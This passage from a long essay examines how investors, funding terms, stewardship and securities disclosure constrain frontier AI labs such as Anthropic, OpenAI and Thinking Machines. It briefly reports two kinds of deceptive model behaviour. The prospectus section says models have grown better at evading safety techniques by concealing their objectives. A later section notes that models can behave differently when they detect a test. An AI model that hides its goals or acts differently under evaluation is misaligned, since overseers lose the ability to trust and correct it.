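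These accounts rest on unnamed sources. According to Hu and colleagues, the request wasn't legally binding and didn't cover existing investments. An investor who ignored it mainly risked losing a place in OpenAI's next round. But complying would still have limited investors, who had increasingly been funding rival AI companies as a hedge, as Clark pointed out in *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*

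OpenAI's request doesn't seem to have kept its most important backers away from Anthropic for long. Microsoft and Nvidia invested in OpenAI's 2024 round and bought Anthropic shares in November 2026. OpenAI may never have asked them to stay away, since it depended on both for computing power.

If exclusivity did work, it could make a race between labs more dangerous, because an investor who can back only OpenAI has a strong reason to want OpenAI to win. It might also leave fewer labs in the race by depriving some of funding, which would usually make the race less dangerous. But Safe Superintelligence was on the list, so the labs that lost funding could include cautious ones.

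### Anthropic's limits on indirect investors

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up to hold a single investment. A venture fund that wants a bigger stake than it can afford may create an SPV to buy the shares with its clients' money. Menlo Ventures did this with Anthropic in early 2024. Start-ups normally prefer direct investment, but Anthropic agreed to the SPV partly because Menlo had brought it many new customers, according to Semafor's *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*.

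By August 2025 Anthropic was raising about $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation, and it reportedly told Menlo to use its own capital this time. Telecomlive's *OpenAI-rival Anthropic sets limits on how investors can participate* summarises a Business Insider article that cites two unnamed people for this. Because the investor and the lab were the same as in 2024, the change is fairly clear evidence that bargaining power had moved to the lab.

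Anthropic has since put the policy in writing. Its notice, first published in February, states that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock and that any transfer its board has not approved is void (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) noted that most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, and called strict enforcement by Anthropic unlikely. Some SPVs only sign a contract with an authorised shareholder, which is hard for the company to detect. The warning still had an effect, as publicly traded funds that advertised indirect stakes in Anthropic fell sharply, according to RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026).

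Anthropic doesn't recognize people who hold stakes through unapproved SPVs as shareholders, and they have no shareholder rights. Approved shareholders had votes, but before the company listed they needed the board's permission to sell. That weakened their threat to sell, which is often the only threat a small investor can make.

### Large stakes without votes

Google's stake in Anthropic is much better documented. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* cites 2025 court filings showing that Google could own at most 15% of the company and had no votes, board seat or board observer. So even an investor that had put in more than $3 billion and supplied computing power had accepted limits on its formal power.

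The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a side letter, first signed in October 2022, that let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA read internal documents from both companies and found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google. Most of their contact was about technical matters. The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired even material influence, the lowest level of control that its merger rules cover.

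This is stronger evidence than a contract alone, because the CMA looked at how the companies behaved. But it was investigating commercial policy and competition, not safety, and it removed many details from the published decision. It also learned of the side letter only in April 2024, during a separate inquiry into Amazon. The regulator was unaware of an investor's rights for eighteen months, so outsiders may well be unaware of others.

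### Founders who can outvote the board

Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI. In spring 2025, when the company was a few months old, she told potential investors that it was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, according to *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, by Palazzolo and Mascarenhas. The terms reportedly gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board with four other directors, she would cast five of the nine votes.

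The founding team would also reportedly get shares with 100 votes each. Founders with such shares can outvote everyone else while owning just under 1% of a company, whereas they would need about 9% with ten-vote shares like Meta's.

For *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals*, Garfinkle (2025) asked other investors why anyone would back Thinking Machines when its founder can outvote the rest of the board. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought that a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion or two for the team if the business failed, so investors could expect their money back, and they would own a piece of what might become the next Google. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures said that such a vote "invalidates the core function of the board", since the other directors could never decide anything important. Thinking Machines declined to comment.

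The next table separates the terms that official documents or the lab itself confirm from those known through unnamed sources.

| Term | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks backers not to fund five rivals | Unnamed sources cited by Hu and colleagues and the Financial Times | Reported |
| Anthropic tells Menlo not to use an SPV | Two unnamed people cited by Business Insider | Reported |
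| Anthropic bars SPVs and unapproved transfers | Anthropic's own notice | Documented |
| Google holds non-voting shares and can advise managers | CMA decision and court filings | Documented |
| Murati can outvote the rest of her board | The Information's report on the deal | Reported |

The reported terms warrant more caution than usual because a company raising money benefits from rumours that investors will accept almost anything to get in.

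### Why investors keep quiet

Suppose an investor owns 0.1% of a lab worth $400 billion and learns that the lab has weakened its safety tests. The investor thinks this lowers the lab's expected value by $10 billion, so restoring the tests would be worth $10 million to the investor. But an investor with such a small stake is unlikely to change the lab's decision. If an objection has a 2% chance of succeeding, its expected value to the investor is only $200,000.

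Objecting could also get the investor excluded from the next round. If it expects to earn $20 million from that round, and objecting adds a 5% chance of being excluded, the expected cost of objecting is $1 million. The investor says nothing, even though it believes the lab is making a $10 billion mistake.

If the same investor were instead one of only two willing to fund the lab, the lab could not risk excluding it and would have to listen. A 50% chance of restoring the tests would be worth $5 million to the investor, and it would have little to lose by asking.

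An investor who thinks the lab is too slow or too cautious faces the same calculation, so competition among investors protects both careful and careless labs. An oversubscribed lab can also choose investors who already agree with it, which for a cautious lab may mean people who care about safety. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) found that many of Anthropic's early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible.

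### When the lab has to come back for money

Thinking Machines soon risked losing its advantage with investors. In January 2026 Murati dismissed her co-founder Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and several researchers left for OpenAI. The lab was then seeking money at a $50 billion valuation, and The Decoder reported that investors were unsettled and the round could be in jeopardy. A founder with an unbeatable board vote still can't stop researchers from leaving or make anyone invest. Garfinkle had noted that founders need to keep earning such terms, because investors in later rounds will ask for more ordinary ones if the company disappoints.

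Computing is so expensive that a frontier lab has to keep going back to its suppliers as well as its investors. The FTC staff report of January 2025 found that at least one of the partnerships it studied let the cloud company's executives advise the lab. At least one also required the lab to give the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Some cloud companies could see confidential figures on the lab's finances and customers. These rights give a cloud company that invests in a lab early warning of decisions it might dislike, but they don't let it block them.

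In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before the model was available on the partner's cloud. The purpose was commercial, since the cloud company didn't want customers to go straight to the lab. But a partner that was slow to prepare its service, or worried about the model, could in principle delay a launch, though not bring one forward. The FTC gives no example of a partner delaying a launch this way, and its staff removed so many names that readers often can't tell which lab accepted which term. The study covers only three partnerships and relies mostly on documents from before October 2024.

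The FTC also found evidence that cloud suppliers could manage without a partner lab. One wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines it had built or use them itself. A lab would find it harder to replace its supplier, especially if it had only one, because moving to another cloud means rewriting software and perhaps breaking contracts. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, and the CMA treated this as evidence against Google's influence over it.

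Anthropic spread its dependence across more companies when it listed in November 2026. Alongside the offering, it privately sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. According to Zinner, five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Some of these purchases reduced the suppliers' leverage, because they gave Anthropic about $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have had to meet conditions to get. Google had promised Anthropic up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions. It paid about $10 billion for its new shares, which reduced the remaining commitment to $10 billion. AMD paid $2.5 billion, which counts toward its earlier $5 billion commitment.

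Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic fell behind on its payments, Broadcom would negotiate as supplier, shareholder and possibly lender.

Anthropic's revenue will determine whether its suppliers ever get a chance to press it. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $117 billion it expects to keep from the share sales would cover bills of that size for about 20 months. After a market crash or a bad year for sales, Anthropic would have to ask some of the same companies for easier terms, without many other investors to turn to.

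Anthropic's need for money has already affected which investors it will accept. In a 2025 memo to staff, chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged that investment from Gulf states could enrich dictators. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to Winsome Marketing's *What Does Anthropic's $170B Valuation Mean?*, which cites Wired. The memo was about fundraising, not about testing or releasing models, but it shows that a lab can still feel short of capital when investors are competing to fund it.

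### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic made a safety decision that some of its investors disliked, and reporters asked those investors about it before the outcome was known. Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei refused two days later, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

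President Trump then ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The lost contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Investors worried more about the supply-chain-risk label. Hegseth had said every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's products in any part of its business, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers.

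Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which drew on seven people familiar with the investors' talks, reported that investors told Anthropic's executives they supported the company but wanted the dispute with the Pentagon resolved. Amodei spoke to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration. Some investors were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem".

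Reuters did not report that any investor asked Anthropic to drop its two limits. Some investors thought Amodei couldn't be seen to give in, because employees and customers had rallied to the company over its refusal. Investors therefore had reasons to favor either choice, since Anthropic could also have lost staff and sales by giving in.

Mathews interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Most of the roughly 270 smaller investors could not affect the outcome, whatever they said, and some of the six held their stakes only through special purpose vehicles (SPVs).

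Amazon had far more at stake and was more cautious in what it said to the government. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth. An industry group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did send a letter expressing concern about the label, but the letter didn't name Anthropic. Other investors stayed silent in public. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they opposed the company.

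Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had resumed talks with the Pentagon by 5 March. Investors may have encouraged this, but Amodei had his own reasons to want a settlement. When the talks failed to remove the label, the company fought it in two courts, with different results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Her order blocked the wider campaign, including the instruction to contractors not to do unrelated business with the company, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). So Anthropic won on the point that had worried its investors most. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 under a different law that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and bar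 its use in defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The case isn't over. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

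Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist investors. It had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, so nobody could threaten to withhold money it needed that month. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks. By May it was seeking a valuation above $900 billion, so the dispute did not deter investors. A lab with one month of cash left, like the hypothetical lab Tarn, might have wanted to refuse just as much but been unable to.

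### Safer or only less supervised

Investors' lack of bargaining power helped Anthropic keep two limits on its models, or at least did not prevent it from doing so. They would have had just as little power to object if Amodei had accepted Hegseth's terms. Hable and others who admired the refusal had as little power to insist on it as Tohme had to reverse it.

Investors with little bargaining power supervise a lab less, which makes it safer only if its leaders are more cautious than those investors would have been. Anthropic's leaders were probably more cautious in March 2026, when investors mostly wanted to calm the dispute and Amodei was prepared to lose customers. That may not hold for Anthropic's next decision, or for another lab. Safety also depends on who else can restrain the leaders. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors, whereas Murati reportedly has enough votes to overrule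 every other director at Thinking Machines.

Labs could use their bargaining power to protect safety decisions directly. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019, when it made investors sign agreements that put its charter ahead of their returns. The newer terms in the table mostly give labs control over who invests and who votes. None requires a lab to test a model or lets anyone stop a release.

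## Due diligence, disclosure and stewardship as checks on AI labs

An investor who thinks a lab is reckless can ask questions before investing, write conditions into the contract, check on the lab afterwards, vote against its directors, criticise it in public or sell its stake. Large investors and their advisers have published several guides to using these methods with AI companies. The guides contain good questions but few ways to make a lab answer them, and some are better suited to companies that use AI than to the labs that build it.

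### Questions before investing

Due diligence is the research investors do before they invest. One of the most detailed guides for AI is *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), by the Australian fund manager Alphinity and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance issues that many investors already assess. An investor following the guide first looks for harmful uses of AI, using a list of 27 uses in nine industries. The investor then gives the company a point for each of ten signs of good governance, such as a public AI policy. A total of 0–3 is weak, 4–7 is moderate and 8–10 is strong. If the results are worrying, the investor can ask 42 more detailed questions based on Australia's eight AI ethics principles.

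In the guide's example, an Australian consumer company wants to use AI in marketing and customer service. The company scores 5 out of 10, losing points because it has no public policy, targets, staff programme, record of incidents or published figures. The investor interviews the company's AI officer and then makes four requests, one of which is to publish a policy. The investor does all the scoring, from public documents and the company's own answers, and nobody else has to verify the scores.

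*Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) argues that this kind of assessment both reduces risk and increases long-term value. That is plausible for a consumer company that avoids a scandal, but less obvious for a lab that would give up billions by finishing its tests.

Venture funds have a much looser set of commitments from Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of founders and investors. Signatories promise to commit their organisations to responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, test for safety and keep improving. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported that 35 investors had signed. A draft two months earlier asked funds to consider the commitments during due diligence and encourage their portfolio companies to adopt them, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*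 (2023). A fund could meet that request by raising the subject once. The commitments are voluntary, so a fund that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment.

Pension funds and endowments can also question the venture funds they invest in. PRI's *Responsible Investment DDQ for Venture Capital Limited Partners* is a questionnaire that helps them find out how a fund handles ESG risks. But Pandian and Dunbar, who work at PRI, heard that some institutions were afraid to press venture funds on such issues in case the funds refused their money. PRI also notes that successful funds compete for founders rather than for institutions' money. A pension fund may therefore avoid raising concerns so that it can stay in a venture fund, and the venture fund may do the same so that it can take part in a lab's next funding round.

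### How many investors ask

Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) covered the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI, plus two start-up accelerators. Three of the twelve had publicly committed to considering responsible technology when investing, and one stated that it checked for human rights problems. None answered Amnesty's letters, so the count relies on public documents and may miss private practices. The sample included Lightspeed, now a large shareholder in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had named "trust and safety" and "risk management" as labels for a campaign against technology.

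A later survey by Reframe Venture and its partners questioned 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, Fehlinger (2026) reported that 73% thought companies with more responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, only 14%, or about eight people, rated their firm's assessment of AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise. UK Private Capital (2026) reported that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

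The true figures for venture funds are probably lower, because the organisers promote responsible AI and investors who care about it were more likely to reply. The respondents are optimistic largely because large corporate customers want AI that is secure and reliable. That demand gives a lab a reason to fix faults its customers would notice, but less reason to worry about a catastrophe that mostly harms other people.

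Pressure from the institutions that invest in the funds may be growing. About half of the 56 investors expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) summarises an earlier study of such institutions, which found that 75% considered harm from data and AI a significant long-term investment risk.

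### Scoring Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough about itself for an outsider to try to assess it against Alphinity and CSIRO's ten indicators. The evidence in the table comes mainly from Anthropic's prospectus and policies, as described by Sharma and in *Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (Gadinis, 2026).

| Indicator | Public evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | A board committee helps oversee model safety | Yes |
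| Board capability | The chief executive, an AI researcher, is a director | Yes |
| Public policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 | Yes |
| Sensitive uses | Ban on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Targets | Thresholds that trigger tests, which may not count as targets | Unclear |
| Person responsible | A Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
| Staff awareness | An investor would have to ask | Unclear |
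| Part of normal business | A team tests for cyberattack abilities before each release | Yes |
| Incident tracking | Monitoring doesn't cover every deployment | Unclear |
| Published figures | Test results for its models | Yes |

Anthropic scores at least 7, and one more good answer would make it "strong". This beats the consumer company's score, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model. None of the ten indicators covers whether a company has ever delayed a product for safety or whether anyone can overrule the chief executive, so a lab could score 10 and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous.

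The guide's other steps don't fill the gap. Its list of harmful uses is divided by industry, but customers in every industry use a frontier model. One of the 42 questions is more useful because it is about whether independent experts evaluate a company's models, particularly general-purpose ones. Public documents can show that such an evaluation took place, but they are less likely to show what the evaluators could examine, what they wanted to change and whether managers listened.

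### Terms at signing

An investor can turn a due diligence question into a condition of funding. For example, it could pay half the money up front and the rest only after outside experts have tested the lab's next model. Investors in frontier labs are already familiar with conditional funding, and both SoftBank and Amazon attached conditions to their investments in OpenAI.

Neither company's reported conditions required safety testing. SoftBank's investment arm signed the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments in 2023, but that evidently didn't lead SoftBank to include safety in the main published terms of its largest AI deal. SoftBank may have asked OpenAI about safety in private, but asking would have given it much less power than its contractual right to withhold up to $20 billion.

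### Monitoring after the investment

Stewardship means using votes, meetings and public statements to influence a company in which one already owns shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about 1.5% of all listed shares, spread over nearly 9,000 companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). It is therefore close to being a universal owner, which loses money when one company harms the rest of the economy, so it has more reason than most investors to try stewardship.

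The fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, set out what it expects of companies in August 2023. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, holds boards accountable for how companies develop and use AI. It says companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should give auditors or regulators enough information to verify this. It also says they should manage risks to society as well as to profits, with extra controls for systems that could do severe harm. The paper calls for independent verification and regular audits but doesn't describe any audit by the fund itself. A year later Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more.

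These expectations fit frontier labs better than the ten indicators do, because they cover training, testing and severe risks. Hannes Snellman's *Responsible AI* lists similar expectations from the International Corporate Governance Network, an investors' association. A company does not have to meet either set of expectations to remain in an investor's portfolio.

*Plugging the AI transparency gap* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025) is the best record of what happens when investors follow up. The alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, runs a coalition of 64 investors who manage $11.3 trillion. Between 2022 and 2024, the investors asked 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, and 19 did. Some companies told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. But ChatGPT appeared just after the campaign began, and governments were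 drafting AI laws, so many of the 19 might have published principles anyway.

The coalition now asks for more, including evidence that companies apply their principles and assess how AI affects human rights. The alliance's researchers check what companies publish against these requests, which provides some outside verification. But they can't tell from these documents whether a company's models are safe.

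By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies that investors had approached had replied, and 31 had agreed to a meeting. The companies closest to frontier AI were among the least responsive. The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta engaged poorly with investors, and that most chip companies were fairly open but AMD and Nvidia were not. Microsoft, by contrast, gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer. Even investors with $11.3 trillion between them couldn't reliably get a meeting with Alphabet, which didn't need their money in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and the alliance mentions AI start-ups only as a possible future target for investors.

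### Voting, criticism and sale

If meetings with a company fail, shareholders can vote. Many funds follow proxy advisers, firms that study each company's ballot and recommend how to vote. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added a policy on AI to its American guidelines for 2025. It would normally oppose directors over their handling of AI only if poor oversight had already caused material harm to shareholders. The policy therefore penalizes past failures, and it doesn't cover a lab that endangers the public without harming its shareholders. Where founders hold most of the votes, as at Meta and Alphabet, other shareholders can't remove a director the founders want to keep, whatever a proxy adviser recommends.

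Investors can also criticise a company publicly. The World Benchmarking Alliance recommends naming companies that don't respond, and does so in its own report. Criticism costs much less than a campaign to win a vote, and it may matter to staff, customers or regulators even if the founders ignore it. But an investor hoping to join a lab's next funding round has good reason not to criticise the lab publicly.

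An investor's last resort is to sell its shares. Since 2025 the Norwegian fund has used language models to search for public information about every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio. RTÉ reported that the search can reveal links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours, and that the fund has sold several holdings before other investors reacted. Selling protects the fund from losses but does less to change the company, which keeps the same managers and cash. A search of public information would also be unlikely to reveal that a lab had skipped a safety test.

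### What a prospectus must disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If its prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness.

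Suppose Anthropic had hidden a failed safety test when it sold its shares at $83, and the price had fallen to $63 by the time the news came out and shareholders sued. Those who bought in the offering and still held their shares could claim up to $20 a share, or about $22.5 billion for all 1.127 billion shares. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Even so, a claim of that size would give it a strong reason not to hide the test.

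Shareholders can also sue a company for presenting a problem as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle such a lawsuit over a privacy flaw in its social network Google+. Shareholders had accused it of leaving its general warnings about such risks unchanged after it found the flaw.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. In unusually stark terms, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". Claude writes much of the company's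 code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also doubts that insurers could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The two reactions are compatible, because Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a company selling shares but mild for one whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

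Anthropic also warns investors that it may put its mission before their returns. On the cover of its prospectus, it describes its directors' duties under the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. In a letter at the front, the founders recall holding back the company's most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Shareholders who read this will find it hard to claim they were misled if Anthropic delays another model.

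Anthropic's promise to pursue humanity's benefit is hard to enforce. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come if pursuing the public benefit became costly.

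Securities law makes it expensive for a lab to lie to investors about a danger, but it doesn't stop the lab from describing the danger accurately and releasing the model anyway. A thorough warning also makes the lab harder to sue afterwards. Securities law compensates only investors, and Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies need a second kind of prospectus, covering the risks to everyone else. Universal owners, whose holdings span the whole economy, could also use such a prospectus.

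### Independent evaluation and a 90-day delay

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules for itself and fairly open about how it applies them, but weaker at monitoring whether the rules work. At Enron, FTX and many other companies, insiders knew about serious failures well before outsiders did. Insiders at a frontier lab may not know about its failures, because models can behave differently when they detect a test, as Anthropic acknowledges its own have done.

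An independent evaluator could help with this, and Gadinis notes that Anthropic is working to develop one. It would also help investors, few of whom could test a frontier model themselves. How much an evaluator helps depends on who chooses and pays it, and whether it can publish findings the lab dislikes. Financial auditors work for the companies they check, and several of the scandals Gadinis lists happened at audited companies.

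An evaluator can find a problem, but someone else has to act on it. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, divides the missed-revenue test into three questions: who has the authority to pause the release, whether the company can afford a 90-day delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules.

Public documents answer the first part fairly well for Anthropic. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment and its plan for the model are adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto in one of the situations where a lab is most likely to convince itself that a release is justified. However, the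 veto comes from company policy, not the charter, and Sharma thinks investors should still ask how disagreements between managers, the board and the trust would end.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion of profit. If a 90-day delay cost a third of that quarter's revenue and didn't reduce expenses, Anthropic would lose $5.6 billion in sales and make a loss of about $3.8 billion. That is roughly 1.5% of the $250 billion or so it had after listing, so it can easily afford to wait now, even though its computing bills are rising. It may be less able to once it has spent that money, and the calculation leaves out any fall in the share price or loss of customers.

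The published rules cover the third part in the least detail. Sharma recommends immediately escalating the problem to a board committee, making a plan to correct it, and setting clear consequences for anyone who overrides a safeguard without permission.

Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms themselves. Under the trust agreement filed with the prospectus, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and keep them throughout the case. Even with the founders' special share excluded from the total, someone who bought every share in the November offering would have had only about 8%.

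### Cases of investor restraint

No clear example of an investor persuading an AI lab to delay or restrict a model, or to test it more carefully, has emerged from press accounts of the *Musk v. Altman* documents, the published findings of the American and British competition regulators or the World Benchmarking Alliance's report. A few cases come close, but a clear example would make the argument that investors can restrain a reckless lab much stronger.

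Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety committee gave Microsoft, an investor, a direct role in safety decisions and may have improved some of them. But Microsoft bypassed the committee for the GPT-4 trial in India.

Shareholders got Microsoft to commission an outside study of its effects on human rights, which the World Benchmarking Alliance describes as good practice. They were worried about government agencies using Microsoft's technology against minorities. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to do the study and published the findings. This was a success for stewardship, though it concerned Microsoft's customers and not the testing or release of a frontier model. The 19 companies that published AI principles are a weaker example, because a company can do that without changing any product.

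Anthropic's decision to hold back its most capable model is the kind of decision at issue here, but the founders credit themselves with it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, investors mostly wanted the company to de-escalate. The changes to OpenAI's restructuring that protected safety decisions came largely from two attorneys general.

Investors may have restrained labs privately. A lab has little reason to announce that a shareholder talked it out of something dangerous, and the shareholder would probably keep quiet to stay on good terms. But investors also have reasons to hide pressure for speed, and some of that pressure has become public anyway, as in Nadella's messages to Altman and analysts' questions to Google. The lack of known examples of restraint is therefore some evidence that investors restrain labs less often, or at least less forcefully, than they push them to move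 quickly.

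## What studies of other industries show about investors and safety

Clear cases of investors making a company safer or more dangerous are easier to find outside AI. American government agencies record injuries and leaks at thousands of factories, nursing homes and chemical plants. These places change owners often, so researchers can estimate how investors affect safety on average.

Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 6.7 to 5.7 a year at factories with a new owner, and from 6.7 to 6.5 at similar factories that keep their old one. The extra fall of 0.8 is the estimated effect of the new owner. This estimate is correct only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new owner, which may not be true because investors don't choose companies at random.

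### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Stock market analysts forecast company earnings, and managers who expect to fall slightly short may look for ways to close the gap. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers get hurt as a result, using injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a repost of the researchers' article.

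In a study by Caskey and Ozel, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After controlling for other factors, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at 5–15%. The companies that met or just beat forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusually low discretionary spending, which can include spending on safety.

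This correlation could arise without any manager worrying about analysts, since a rush of orders could both tire workers and help a company meet its forecast. But companies that comfortably beat their forecasts presumably had busy periods too, and their workers got hurt less often.

Analysts may also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts' attention could encourage safety in general, while their forecasts could still encourage managers to cut corners when earnings are close to the forecast.

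### Deaths in nursing homes

A private equity firm buys whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to patients when such firms bought American nursing homes. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and found that private equity ownership increased deaths by 11%.

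Nursing homes took in healthier patients after private equity firms bought them, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) addressed this by using how far patients lived from a home owned by a private equity firm. People tend to choose a home nearby, and living near one of these homes should have little to do with how ill they are. The researchers also compared each home with itself before the purchase, which removes any permanent differences between homes.

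The main weakness is that the 11% applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, and others may have fared differently. An early version of *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* put the increase slightly lower, at 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

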